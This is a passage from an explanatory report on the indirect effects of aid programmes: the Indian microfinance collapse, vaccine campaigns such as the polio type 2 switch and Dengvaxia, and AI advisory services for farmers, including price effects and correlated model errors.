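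| Wage earnings per week | −86 rupees | 855 rupees |

Microcredit fell by about half, daily wages by about 4% and weekly wage earnings by about 10%. Even a household that had never borrowed and kept its 3.5 days of casual work a week would have lost about 22 rupees a week, or 1,160 rupees a year, from the lower daily wage. That is close to the 1,297 rupees of credit the average household lost.

Consumption fell too. When a district's exposure was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how much districts typically differ, each household spent 151 rupees a month less and had 626 rupees less microcredit. Over a year the drop in spending comes to 1,812 rupees, so

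1,812 / 626 ≈ 2.9

Consumption fell by 2.9 rupees for each rupee of lost credit. That is close to the multiplier of 2.5 from the Kenyan cash trial, but the calculation is rough. The lenders who shared their records held only about 18% of the market, so the researchers took the fall in credit from a household survey that covered only 2012.

Breza and Kinnan think the fall in credit affected districts partly by reducing spending and partly by reducing investment. Families put off building and repairing houses, which left less work for local labourers. Investment in non-farm businesses fell by almost 20% for each standard deviation of exposure. Wages fell somewhat more outside farming than on farms, as we would expect if lower spending played a part, because farmers can sell their crops elsewhere while businesses such as barbers depend on local customers. But this difference could be due to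 chance, so the study can't show how much each channel contributed. It found no measurable effect in towns near state capitals, where people had other sources of credit and work.

*Measuring the equilibrium impacts of credit* (Ideas for India, 2018), the researchers' summary of an early draft, reported a larger fall in wages, of 5–9%. It found that the poorest fifth, who live largely from casual labour, suffered most from lower wages, while middle-wealth families, who are often best placed to expand a business with a loan, cut their consumption most. The 2021 revision, the source of the 4% figure, found no clear change in the share of households below the poverty line.

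### Fewer friends in the village

Poor families have long borrowed from friends and relatives and helped one another through bad months. A formal lender gives some of them less reason to keep up those ties. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit Markets*, studied 75 villages in Karnataka, another southern state. A lender planned to enter all of them but reached only 43 before a series of crises stopped it. The researchers recorded who lent to, advised and visited whom in 2006, before the lender had entered any of the villages, and again in 2012.

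The chance that any two households had a tie fell by 11% more in Karnataka villages with microfinance than in those without. In Hyderabad, where a lottery decided which neighbourhoods the lender entered first, there were 22% fewer ties in the early neighbourhoods. Either result alone could be chance. If microfinance had no effect, differences at least this large would appear roughly one time in 13 in Karnataka and one in 16 in Hyderabad. The evidence is stronger because the researchers formed their hypotheses in Karnataka before they looked at the Hyderabad data.

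A statistical model sorted households into likely and unlikely borrowers. Ties between two unlikely borrowers broke at least as often as other ties, which is surprising because one would expect these households to hold on to each other, especially if their borrowing friends were drifting away. In Karnataka villages without microfinance, 48% of ties between unlikely borrowers survived to 2012. In villages with microfinance, the figure was almost 6 percentage points lower, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Ties for advice weakened as well as ties for money.

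Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model of a town square. People go there to keep up friendships, and two friends stay in touch only if both turn up. If everyone goes on 90% of days, two friends meet on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of days. Once likely borrowers need fewer favours, they come less often, which makes the trip less worthwhile for everyone else. If unlikely borrowers then cut back to 80% of days, two of them meet on only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of days, although neither has taken a loan or lost interest in the other.

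The loss of ties had a financial cost. In Karnataka, unlikely borrowers in the microfinance villages borrowed less from friends and from self-help groups. In Hyderabad, when unlikely borrowers lost 1,000 rupees of income, they cut non-food spending by 58 rupees in neighbourhoods that got microfinance late and by 129 rupees in those that got it early. Average income among these families had not changed, so a comparison of average living standards alone would have shown no harm.

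Broken friendships may have caused the bigger cuts in spending, but other explanations are possible. For example, borrowers may have become less willing to give to neighbours in trouble. Earlier research found that the lenders' group meetings brought members closer together, so microfinance may have strengthened ties among borrowers while weakening them in the rest of the village.

### Slow gains and fast losses

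The benefits of a new lender build up over years, because people have to find a use for the money and then expand. In Hyderabad the first results were modest, but after a longer period existing businesses in the neighbourhoods with early access earned 28% more profit, and the average wage bill had more than doubled. Losses come faster because most microloans last about a year, and a lender that runs short of money makes no new loan when the old one ends. Most of the credit disappeared this way in 2011 and 2012.

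The repayments add to the damage. Suppose a microfinance company lends a village 100,000 rupees every year and collects each loan a year later with 25,000 rupees of interest.

| Year | Village borrows | Village repays | Change in cash to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100,000 | 0 | +100,000 |
| Each later year | 100,000 | 125,000 | −25,000 |
| Year the lender stops | 0 | 125,000 | −125,000 |

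In an ordinary year, the borrowers' extra earnings may cover the 25,000 rupees. Few villages could raise 125,000, and families that don't get the new loan they had planned on have to cut spending at the same time as their neighbours.

Other lenders could not quickly fill the gap. A new lender needs local branches and staff, and it usually offers large loans only to people who have already repaid small ones, so a borrower who lost her lender also lost the value of her repayment record. Bank lending to the exposed districts did not rise to compensate. Ties with friends were also slow to return. In Hyderabad, neighbourhoods that had received microfinance for longer still had fewer such ties about two years after the lender shut down.

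The evidence that adding and removing credit have different effects is more about the speed of those effects than their size. In Thailand, a 43% rise in short-term credit raised wages by about 7%, while in India, a fall in credit of about half lowered them by 4%. Breza and Kinnan could also reproduce the fall in Indian wages in a model where adding and removing credit have equal and opposite effects. Some effects of credit also last after it is withdrawn. In Hyderabad, the businesses of people who had one before the lender arrived were still more profitable after it left, while those of more reluctant entrepreneurs had become less profitable.

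How a withdrawal happens can also matter. It seems to have mattered when the United States stopped its aid in 2025, and it might matter if a company switched off an AI service that people had built their work around. Outside Andhra Pradesh, borrowers kept repaying even though many could not expect a new loan soon. Executives at six lenders attributed this partly to loan officers, who kept visiting the villages and explaining the delays. Lending began to recover in 2013, after India's central bank became the lenders' sole regulator and other states could no longer issue ordinances like Andhra Pradesh's.

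## What did vaccine campaigns cause beyond protecting the vaccinated?

Vaccine campaigns probably have the largest good second-order effects of any aid programme. A vaccinated child is less likely to pass an infection on, so children who missed the vaccine are safer too. Polio cases fell from more than 350,000 in 1988 to 37 in 2016, according to *Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines* (Ramirez Gonzalez, Farrell and colleagues, 2017). More than 20 million people can walk today because of the campaign against polio.

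Vaccine campaigns have also done harm. Live virus from an oral polio vaccine spread and paralysed children, low rubella vaccine coverage shifted infections towards women of childbearing age, and scandals over one vaccine made parents less willing to accept others.

### How the unvaccinated gain

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is with R0, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. Suppose R0 is 5. If half the population is immune, each case leads to 2.5 new ones, so 100 cases become 250 and then 625. If 84% are immune, each case leads to 0.8 new ones, so 100 cases become 80 and then 64, and the outbreak dies out. The turning point comes when each case leads to exactly one more. If v is the immune share, that happens when

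R0 × (1 − v) = 1, so v = 1 − 1/R0

For an R0 of 5, the threshold is 80%. Measles usually has an R0 of 12 to 18, which puts its threshold at 92–94%. If a measles vaccine works in 95% of children, 97–99% of children have to receive it. Once a population is above the threshold, the unvaccinated are protected as long as the others keep getting vaccinated.

The formula assumes that everybody mixes evenly, which can mislead planners. A country with average immunity of 85% looks safe from a disease with an R0 of 5, but in a district where only 40% are immune, each case still leads to three more.

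A trial in western Canada measured how much vaccinating children against flu protects the unvaccinated people around them. In *Effect of Influenza Vaccination of Children on Infection Rates in Hutterite Communities*, Loeb and colleagues (2010) studied 49 colonies of Hutterites, a religious group who live and farm communally. They chose at random whether each colony's children would be offered a flu vaccine or, for comparison, a hepatitis A vaccine. About four fifths of the children took part. Among colony members who received neither vaccine, 3.1% caught confirmed influenza in colonies where the children had the flu vaccine, against 7.6% in the other colonies. They estimated the protection at 61%, although the margin of error runs from 8% to 83%.

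Herd protection also distorts ordinary trials, as neighbours' gains did in the invented village of 100 households. In 1985 researchers in Matlab, Bangladesh, randomly assigned women and children to receive a cholera vaccine or a placebo. *Herd Immunity Conferred by Killed Oral Cholera Vaccines in Bangladesh* (Ali et al., 2005) reanalysed the data, grouping people by how many of those around them had been vaccinated.

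| Cholera cases per 1,000 people in the first year | Under about 28% coverage nearby | Over about 50% coverage nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine group | 2.66 | 1.27 |
| Placebo group | 7.01 | 1.47 |
| Apparent protection from the vaccine | 62% | 14% |

Placebo takers in the second column were 79% less likely to get cholera than those in the first. A researcher who saw only the second column would miss this and conclude that the vaccine was nearly useless. Coverage was not randomly assigned, however, so families in high-coverage areas may also have had cleaner water or better hygiene. The Canadian trial does not have that weakness.

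### When the vaccine itself spreads

The oral polio vaccine contains live but weakened poliovirus. A vaccinated child sheds the virus for some weeks, and other children who pick it up can become immune without being vaccinated. This makes the vaccine very good at stopping polio where sanitation is poor.

The same property can do harm. Where few children are immune, the weakened virus can pass from child to child for months and mutate until it paralyses people and spreads as easily as the original, or wild, virus. Health officials call this circulating vaccine-derived polio. More rarely, the weakened virus paralyses a vaccinated child or a close contact without starting an outbreak.

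Poliovirus has three types, and until 2016 the standard oral vaccine contained all of them. Wild type 2 last appeared in 1999, so the type 2 component could no longer prevent any wild polio. According to *OPV Cessation*, a page from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that runs the campaign, that component caused over 90% of vaccine-derived outbreak cases. It also caused about 200 of the rarer paralysis cases each year.

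The initiative therefore decided to remove type 2 from the oral vaccine. In April 2016, within about two weeks, 155 countries and territories switched to a vaccine with only types 1 and 3. They had to switch together because a country that kept using type 2 could export a mutated virus to countries that had stopped, where babies born after the switch would have no immunity to it.

Every country was to give children at least one dose of the injected polio vaccine as insurance. This vaccine contains killed virus, so it can't cause polio. It protects children well against paralysis but does much less to stop the virus spreading through the gut.

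### The conditions for the switch

Planners knew some outbreaks would follow, because the old vaccine had been in use until the last day. They expected three in the first year and fewer in each later year, and planned to stop them with an emergency stock of vaccine containing only type 2.

They also set conditions in advance. The initiative commissioned a final evaluation, *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), which compared those conditions with what happened.

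| Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Independent confirmation that wild type 2 was gone | Met in September 2015 |
| Enough of the new oral vaccine for every country | Met |
| No type 2 vaccine-derived outbreak lasting six months or more | Largely met for known outbreaks, but at least three others were spreading undetected |
| Injected vaccine in every country's routine schedule | Not met: only about half the doses were available, and 20 countries started late |
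| Emergency stock of 750 million type 2 doses | Planners cut it to 519 million |
| Routine vaccination up by 10% a year in the highest-risk countries | Not met |
| Collection and destruction of all leftover old vaccine | Not met: most countries checked fewer than 30% of their health facilities |

The April 2024 draft of the evaluation's table, GPEI's *Trigger, Prerequisites, Readiness, & Other Important Considerations*, is stricter about the third condition, marking it as not met because Nigeria reported an outbreak in Borno state on 28 April 2016, during the switch.

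Only the third condition could delay the switch automatically. According to Ramirez Gonzalez and colleagues, the switch would have moved to April 2017 at the earliest if officials had detected a persistent type 2 outbreak in the six months before September 2015. A shortage of injected vaccine did not trigger a delay, and the switch went ahead even though it was clear by 2015 that there would not be enough. Countries had needed a year's notice to prepare, so most had already committed themselves by the time the evidence was available.

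### Why the outbreaks kept going

The outbreaks started by the old vaccine roughly matched the forecast. Molodecky and Sutter blame the failure mainly on countries being unable to stop them.

Stopping a type 2 polio outbreak required more live type 2 vaccine. A campaign that reached nearly every child ended the outbreak, but when a campaign missed many children, the vaccine virus spread among them and could start another outbreak. Researchers traced 26 separate emergences of type 2 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo over eight years, and 22 came from vaccine used inside the country. All 14 emergences in Nigeria also came from vaccine used there, and one of them caused more than 760 cases in 15 countries.

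Pakistan and Syria quickly ended their early outbreaks with many large rounds of vaccination. Elsewhere, campaigns were often late, too small or badly run. Money did not reach vaccinators by the first day of a campaign, and supervisors did not get to remote areas. In mid-2017 the initiative halved the number of rounds it recommended and the number of children to be vaccinated in each, largely because vaccine was scarce. Manufacturers had already stopped making type 2 vaccine in bulk because strict rules for containing the virus came into force with the switch.

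| Year after the switch | Type 2 cases | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 84 | 7 |
| Fourth | 544 | 21 |
| Fifth | More than 1,000 | 24 |

Countries used about 110 million doses of the emergency vaccine in the third year and about the same in the fourth, although cases had risen more than sixfold. Some also postponed campaigns to wait for a new, more stable type 2 vaccine, which arrived in 2021. The new vaccine has helped, but by May 2024 it too had started at least 15 outbreaks, with 94 cases.

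By then type 2 poliovirus had infected or re-infected 53 countries and paralysed more than 3,300 children, and the initiative had spent over $1.8 billion on responding to outbreaks. In the six years and four months before the switch, there had been 318 cases in 15 countries. Only about one type 2 infection in 2,000 causes paralysis, so the 3,300 later cases imply more than six million infections.

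Molodecky and Sutter call the switch a failure and blame the initiative's leaders for not recognising how serious the problem had become. Nobody had defined failure beforehand or scheduled a formal review. A review after two or three years could have caught the problem while it was still confined to a few countries.

The size of the net harm is less certain than the failure. At the old rate of about 50 outbreak cases a year, there would have been 400 over eight years. Keeping type 2 in the vaccine would also have led to some 200 of the rarer paralysis cases a year, or 1,600. On those figures the switch left about 1,300 more children paralysed than the old vaccine would have done:

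3,300 − 400 − 1,600 = 1,300

Both subtractions could be wrong. The emergency campaigns used hundreds of millions of live type 2 doses, which must also have caused some of the rarer cases. Outbreaks might have grown under the old vaccine too, because countries were cutting back on preventive campaigns.

The injected vaccine seems to have worked as insurance. The draft table cites a modelling estimate that it saved more than 50,000 children from paralysis. Egypt, where over 95% of children get their routine vaccines, had type 2 poliovirus in its sewage for about two years and no paralysed children. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, with routine coverage as low as 38%, had more than 700 cases.

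### Success, then failure

Early assessments of the switch were favourable. In 2017 Ramirez Gonzalez and colleagues called it an "unprecedented and successful public health achievement", referring to the logistics. Every country had stopped using the old vaccine within weeks.

Roland Sutter, then at the World Health Organization (WHO), reached a similar verdict on the disease itself in *Study shows “the switch” was a success*, which described an analysis of stool and sewage samples that 112 countries had collected over the first 15 months. Type 2 virus had rapidly disappeared from most places. He concluded that the withdrawal had achieved its goal, though he noted that outbreaks in Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Horn of Africa were proving hard to stop. Sutter also co-wrote the 2024 evaluation that called the switch a failure. The samples were probably accurate, but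 15 months was too soon to judge, because cases did not rise sharply until the fourth year, when most young children had no immunity to type 2.

In its reply, GPEI accepts the shortcomings but says it based the decision on the best evidence available at the time, and that immunity in some places turned out to be lower than estimated. It adds that type 2 cases fell by about 60% between 2020 and 2023 and were still falling in 2024, but WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) reports that they rose from 396 in 2023 to 448 in 2024.

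The decline came a year later, with 228 cases in 2025 and 80 by 11 August 2026, though some recent cases will not have been reported yet. Paul (2026), in *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says*, reports that campaigns vaccinated 142 million children in 17 African countries. The three types of vaccine-derived virus together have still caused more polio cases in 2026 than wild virus, 112 compared with 18.

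Type 1 poliovirus is the next worry. It paralyses about one in 200 people it infects, ten times the rate for type 2, and vaccine-derived type 1 caused 23 cases in 2026 by 11 August, compared with 3 in all of 2025.

The initiative still plans to withdraw types 1 and 3 from the oral vaccine once wild polio is gone. Molodecky and Sutter want it first to show that it can end outbreaks within six months of their becoming persistent, which they think will take at least five years of maximum effort. They also suggest withdrawing region by region, starting with the safest. The planners of 2016 had rejected a staggered withdrawal because virus could travel from countries still using the vaccine, but it would let the initiative see early whether the plan was working, which a worldwide switch could not do. Molodecky and Sutter also advise making the old vaccine for years after the withdrawal. In 2016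 the initiative could not quickly reverse the switch, so this advice applies to any distributor that withdraws something people depend on.

### Disease that moves to other ages and strains

Rubella is mild in children, but if a woman catches it early in pregnancy, her baby may be born deaf, blind or with a damaged heart. A vaccine that reaches only some children slows the spread of the virus, so those who missed it tend to catch it later, when some of them are pregnant.

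In a simple textbook model where everyone mixes evenly and lives to about L years, the average age at infection is

L / (R0 × (1 − p) − 1)

where p is the share of children vaccinated. With an R0 of 8 and a life of 70 years, unvaccinated populations catch rubella at about 10. The same model gives the chance that a girl will catch it between the ages of 20 and 40.

| Children vaccinated | Average age at infection | Chance of catching rubella between 20 and 40 |
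|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12% |
| 30% | 15 | 14% |
| 50% | 23 | 12% |
| 80% | Most people never catch it | 3% |
| 88% or more | The virus dies out | 0% |

At 50% coverage, the rubella vaccine more than halves infections, but women of childbearing age are no safer than before. At 30%, they are worse off. WHO long advised countries not to introduce the vaccine until they could reach about 80% of children.

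Doctors in Greece began vaccinating one-year-olds against rubella around 1975, without trying to reach most children or protect teenage girls. *Increase in Congenital Rubella Occurrence after Immunisation in Greece* (Panagiotopoulos et al., 1999) found that coverage stayed below 50% throughout the 1980s and that the share of pregnant women without immunity gradually rose. In 1993 an epidemic hit young adults harder than any before it. Doctors confirmed 25 babies with rubella damage, about 25 per 100,000 births, probably the country's largest such outbreak since 1950.

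The actual outcome was worse than the model suggests because rubella comes in waves. Low coverage lengthened the gap between epidemics, so more women reached adulthood without immunity before the next one. Twenty-five babies is a small number, and better diagnosis may explain part of the rise, but the growing share of women without immunity suggests that some of the rise was real.

A vaccine can also shift disease from the strains it covers to others. The first widely used pneumococcal vaccine for infants covered 7 of the more than 90 strains of a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Once the vaccine cleared those seven from children's noses and throats, other strains took their place. In England and Wales, Miller and colleagues (2011) found that severe disease from the seven strains fell by 98% among children under two, while severe disease from the other strains rose by 68%.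 Overall, severe disease from the bacterium still fell by 56% in this age group.

Older people, who had not received the vaccine, also benefited. Severe disease fell by 19% overall among those aged 65 and over, so herd protection outweighed the harm from the replacement strains. Manufacturers have since added more strains to the vaccine. Strain replacement offset part of the benefit, whereas in Greece the children's vaccine probably directly harmed people outside the programme.

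### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

Dengue is a disease with four types. A first infection is often mild, but a second infection with a different type is more likely to be severe, because antibodies from the first can help the virus enter cells. In a child who has never had dengue, a vaccine may act like a silent first infection, making the child's first real infection more likely to be severe.

In April 2016 the Philippine government began giving Sanofi Pasteur's dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, to pupils aged nine and over in three regions. In 2015 researchers had reported that vaccinated children aged two to five were hospitalised for dengue more often than unvaccinated ones in the third year of the trials, so regulators licensed the vaccine only from age nine. Some scientists, including the dengue specialist Scott Halstead, argued that the cause was the lack of an earlier dengue infection, not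 age. If they were right, some of the pupils would still be at risk.

On 29 November 2017 Sanofi announced that its dengue vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had never been infected. The Philippine government suspended its school vaccination programme within days, but more than 800,000 pupils had already had at least one dose. *Effect of Dengue Serostatus on Dengue Vaccine Safety and Efficacy* (Sridhar et al., 2018) estimated the risks over five years for trial participants aged 9 to 16.

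| Hospital stays for dengue per 1,000 children | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had dengue before vaccination | 3.8 | 18.8 | −15.0 |
| Never had dengue | 15.7 | 10.9 | +4.8 |

The increase in the second row could be due to chance if we look only at this age group, but it was clear when Sridhar and colleagues included younger children. If 85% of Filipino pupils had already had dengue, which is plausible because the disease is so common there, vaccinating 1,000 pupils would prevent about 13 hospital stays and cause fewer than one. The programme therefore probably prevented far more cases of severe illness than it caused. But it put children who had never been infected at greater risk, and parents couldn't know without a blood test whether their child was one of them.

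The news led to public hearings, criminal complaints and reports of children's deaths, mostly without proof that the vaccine had caused the deaths. *Vaccine Confidence Plummets in the Philippines Following Dengue Vaccine Scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2019) compared national surveys from before and after the scare.

| Share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are | 2015 | 2018 |
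|---|---|---|
| Important | 93% | 32% |
| Safe | 82% | 21% |
| Effective | 82% | 22% |

The questions were about vaccines in general, so the scare damaged the reputation of vaccines unrelated to dengue. The fall is too large to be explained by sampling error. But the table counts only people who agreed strongly, and some may have moved from strong agreement to a milder "agree". There are also only two surveys, so other events in the three years between them could have contributed.

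In February 2019 the Philippine government declared a measles outbreak, and that year the country had more than 40,000 cases and over 500 deaths. Many news reports blamed Dengvaxia. The scare may well have made the outbreak worse, but it can't be the whole cause, because measles vaccination had been falling for years. WHO and UNICEF reported that first-dose coverage fell from above 80% in 2008 to below 70% in 2017, with most of the decline coming before Sanofi's announcement. The threshold for preventing measles outbreaks is above 90%. The Philippines had also had a large measles outbreak in 2013 and 2014, before any pupil had received Dengvaxia.

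An outbreak on that scale needs many children without immunity, and they accumulate over several years. Thirteen months of lost confidence could have added to their number but could not have produced most of them. Nobody has cleanly separated the two causes.

### The CIA's vaccination drive in Pakistan

The effect of lost trust on vaccination itself is easier to measure in Pakistan. In 2011 the CIA hired a doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in the town of Abbottabad, hoping to get DNA from the children in the house where it believed Osama bin Laden was living. American forces killed bin Laden that May, and newspapers revealed the scheme in July. The Pakistani Taliban, who had long claimed that vaccination campaigns were a cover for Western spies, could now cite a real case.

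Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, compared children who were due their vaccines before the news with those due afterwards. They expected the Taliban's message to have more influence in districts where more people voted for Islamist parties, so vaccination should have fallen further there. Comparing these districts with others would cancel out anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national vaccine shortage.

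"In Vaccines We Trust? The Effects of the CIA's Vaccine Ruse on Immunization in Pakistan" found that vaccination rates fell by 12 to 20% for each standard deviation of additional support for Islamist parties. Suppose two districts had each vaccinated 60 of every 100 children before the ruse became public, and support was one standard deviation higher in the second. The second would then vaccinate about 7 to 12 fewer children per 100 than the first. The CIA's drive was for hepatitis B, but the fall was in routine childhood vaccines, including those against polio and measles.

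The comparison assumes that vaccination rates in the two kinds of district would otherwise have changed in the same way. Violence could have made that assumption false. Militants began killing polio vaccinators in 2012, and some families may have missed their vaccines because no vaccinator came. Those missed vaccines would still be partly a consequence of the scheme, since the killers called the vaccinators spies. Like the comparisons of villages, the estimate also misses any fall that was the same everywhere, so it doesn't measure the total national fall.

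In 2014 the White House announced that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover.

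## Which second-order effects should be expected from services delivered by AI?

AI services can cause many of the same effects as older programmes. Advice that helps farmers grow more can lower the price of their crop, a free tutor can take pupils away from a paid one, and a scandal over one service can put people off others. Researchers have measured price effects for earlier information services, such as radio broadcasts and text messages. For AI services they have mostly measured effects on users, so several of the claims below rest on arguments or on experiments in other settings.

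### When every farmer gets the same good advice

Suppose a chatbot's advice on pests and planting dates raises a country's maize harvest by 10%, and the country does not trade maize. The fall in price depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1%. People eat roughly the same amount of a staple food whatever it costs, so the elasticity is small, say −0.5. If Q is the quantity sold and P the price, then

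Q is proportional to P^(−0.5), so P is proportional to Q^(−2)

The price falls by about 17%, to 1.1^(−2), or 0.83, times its old level. Farm revenue falls by about 9%, to 1.1 × 0.83, or 0.91, times its old level. On a crop that used to sell for $100, buyers gain about $18 from paying less and eating more, and farmers lose about $9, so the country as a whole is about $9 better off.

Farmers without a phone do worst. Suppose half the farmers follow the advice and grow 20% more, while the other half grow the same amount as before.

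| | Harvest | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers who follow the advice | +20% | −17% | −1% |
| Farmers who don't | No change | −17% | −17% |
| All farmers | +10% | −17% | −9% |

A trial comparing farmers with and without the chatbot would correctly show that those with it earn 20% more, but even they earn slightly less than they did before it arrived.

If traders can export the extra maize at a steady world price, however, the local price hardly falls and farm revenue rises by nearly 10%. When the price does fall, many poor farmers recover some of their loss because they also buy maize for part of the year.

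Something similar seems to have happened in Uganda, where a project collected food prices in the main markets and local radio stations broadcast them to farmers. Farmers who knew these prices could refuse a trader's low offer. Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott compared farmers with and without a radio, in districts with and without the broadcasts. Their first study, from 2009, found that informed farmers got about 15% more for their maize.

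*Estimating Impact in Partial vs. General Equilibrium* (2012) re-examined the effects of the broadcasts, allowing for changes in city prices. Millions of farmers had heard them and sold more because they could get a better deal. The extra food pushed city prices down. Traders then offered lower prices to farmers without a radio, who sold less and earned less. The informed farmers still gained, but average crop revenue across all farmers did not change.

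Ordinary comparisons between districts cannot fully rule out other causes, such as a road that opened in the same years. But the losses among farmers without radios are hard to explain if the broadcasts only helped people bargain, and the pattern matches the model's prediction for a service this large.

### Other trials of market information

Giving some farmers price information may also help those who don't receive it. *Price Information, Inter-Village Networks, and 'Bargaining Spillovers'* (Nyarko, 2022) reports a trial in Ghana that gave randomly chosen farmers crop prices by phone. Their yam prices rose by 9% in the first year. Farmers in the control group did not learn the prices from their neighbours, but may have gained anyway. A trader who can't tell which farmers know the city price risks losing the sale if he opens with a low offer, so he may offer everyone more. This explanation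 is speculative, and in the second year the indirect effects were possibly mixed in areas where many farmers had the service. There was no effect for other crops, which farmers and traders haggle over less.

The strongest trial of this kind covered 110 sub-counties of Uganda, each with about 30,000 people. Researchers randomly chose which sub-counties got a mobile phone marketplace that matched crop buyers with sellers and texted them prices. The sub-counties were big enough for the researchers to observe whole markets. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials on poverty, reports that trade between markets increased and that farmers in areas with surplus crops earned more, while the average trader's profit fell significantly.

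ATAI, an initiative that funds research on farming technology, adds that average prices did not change meaningfully. The gap in maize prices between markets shrank by about 6%. Farmers gained partly at the expense of traders, but the gains were too small to transform farmers' lives.

The second-order effects therefore depend on what the advice is about. Tips that raise the harvest add to supply and push prices down, while a service that shows where a crop is scarce moves food to people who will pay more for it. The effects also depend on scale. *Scaling Agricultural Policy Interventions* uses a model of Ugandan farming to study a subsidy for modern inputs such as fertiliser, and finds that both the average gain and how it is divided between farmers differ between a local trial and a national programme.

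Advice can also raise the price of what farmers buy. In GiveDirectly's Malawi pilot, a recipient sent a chatbot a photo of her yellowing maize and was told it needed more potassium and nitrogen. If a whole district got that advice in the same week, the fertiliser dealer could run out, and even farmers who never used the chatbot could pay more. Nobody has measured this, but Malawi imports fertiliser with scarce dollars, so extra stock might be slow to arrive.

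### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

The largest AI service for poor farmers so far is a forecast of when the monsoon will arrive, which India's agriculture ministry texted to 38 million farmers in 2025. The start of the rains is crucial for more than 100 million Indian farmers, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, the University of Chicago research group that worked with the ministry. The university says the messages gave up to four weeks' notice. Precision Development (2025), a non-profit that led the design of the messages and tested them with farmers, reports that they went to 13 states.

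Forecasting that far ahead is difficult. When researchers tested AI weather models on the monsoon, most beat historical averages about 15 days ahead but were only about as good as those averages at 30 days in the core monsoon zone. The researchers therefore combined AI models with a statistical model of what a farmer would expect from past seasons, which gave better long-range forecasts than any of the models alone. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) reports that the blended forecasts captured an unusual pause of several weeks in the monsoon's progress.

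Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* says the messages helped farmers decide when to plant, whether to buy more seed, and whether to switch crops or wait. In the ministry's phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions, but the surveys had no comparison group. The published results cover forecast accuracy and reported behaviour, but not harvests, wages or prices.

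*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence that farmers respond to forecasts. The trial randomly assigned 250 Indian villages to receive a long-range monsoon forecast, insurance or neither. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on inputs. The trial could not measure effects on the price of rice, because 250 villages are too few to change it.

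Forecasts also affect landless labourers who don't receive them. Rosenzweig and Udry found that where India's long-range monsoon forecasts were accurate, farm investment, migration and rural wages responded to them. They estimate that equally accurate forecasts across the country would be worth tens of billions of rupees to farmers and wage workers.

An earlier paper by Rosenzweig and Udry, *Rainfall Forecasts, Weather, and Wages over the Agricultural Production Cycle* (2014), concluded that forecasts put workers in better places on average but made wages more volatile, because the forecasts were sometimes wrong. Suppose 40 of a village's 100 labourers normally leave for the city before planting. If a forecast of good rain persuades 20 of them to stay, 80 people compete for planting work instead of 60, and the daily wage falls. If the rain then fails, the same 80 compete for the little harvest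 work available. Better AI forecasts should reduce this problem, though more farmers and labourers will act on them.

### One mistake, repeated everywhere

Human advisers make different mistakes from one another, but if millions of people rely on one model, many of them may get the same wrong answer at the same time. So far this rests mainly on a simple argument rather than on direct evidence.

Suppose a million farmers ask how to treat a new pest, and a farmer who uses the wrong treatment loses 20% of the harvest. If they ask thousands of advisers, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, about 50,000 farmers get bad advice. If they all ask one model that has the same 5% chance of being wrong and gives everyone the same answer, the average is still 50,000, but there is a 5% chance that all million get bad advice and a 95% chance that none do.

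The two kinds of mistake have very different effects on everyone else. With scattered mistakes, the total harvest falls by 1% and the price rises by about 2% at the elasticity used above. With the shared mistake, the harvest falls by 20% and the price rises by 56% (0.8^(−2) ≈ 1.56), including for families who buy maize and have never used the model. A farmer who has lost part of her crop also can't borrow grain from neighbours who have lost the same share of theirs.

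Asking a second model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many models' answers to the same questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

The mistakes may also be worse in the places that aid programmes serve. GiveDirectly found in Rwanda that models have much more information about capital cities like Kigali than about markets and services in the villages. The chatbot in its Malawi pilot draws on an answer bank based on national farming guidelines, which makes invented advice less likely. But if a guideline is wrong for the soil in one district, every user there gets the same poor answer. Government farm advisers would probably have given the same advice, but to fewer people.

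A shared mistake is easier to correct, however, because the company or charity can change the answer for every user in a day, while retraining thousands of advisers takes years. This only helps once somebody notices the mistake, and a crop failure may not be visible until harvest.

### Local teachers, clinicians and shops

Free food takes customers from farmers, and a free AI tutor can take pupils from a woman who gives lessons after school. Suppose she has 20 pupils who pay $2 a week each, and could earn $30 a week doing something else. If eight pupils switch to the free tutor, her income falls from $40 to $24 and she stops teaching. The 12 pupils who stayed with her, perhaps because their families have no smartphone, then lose their lessons. If she uses AI herself to prepare lessons and mark work, she might instead take 30 pupils at a lower price, including some who could not afford her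 before.

Online labour markets have shown both effects. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an AI assistant. The workers resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved most. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) studied freelancers on the platform Upwork. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers in the most exposed occupations, such as writing, got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Neither study covers village teachers or nurses, whose pupils and patients usually have fewer alternatives.

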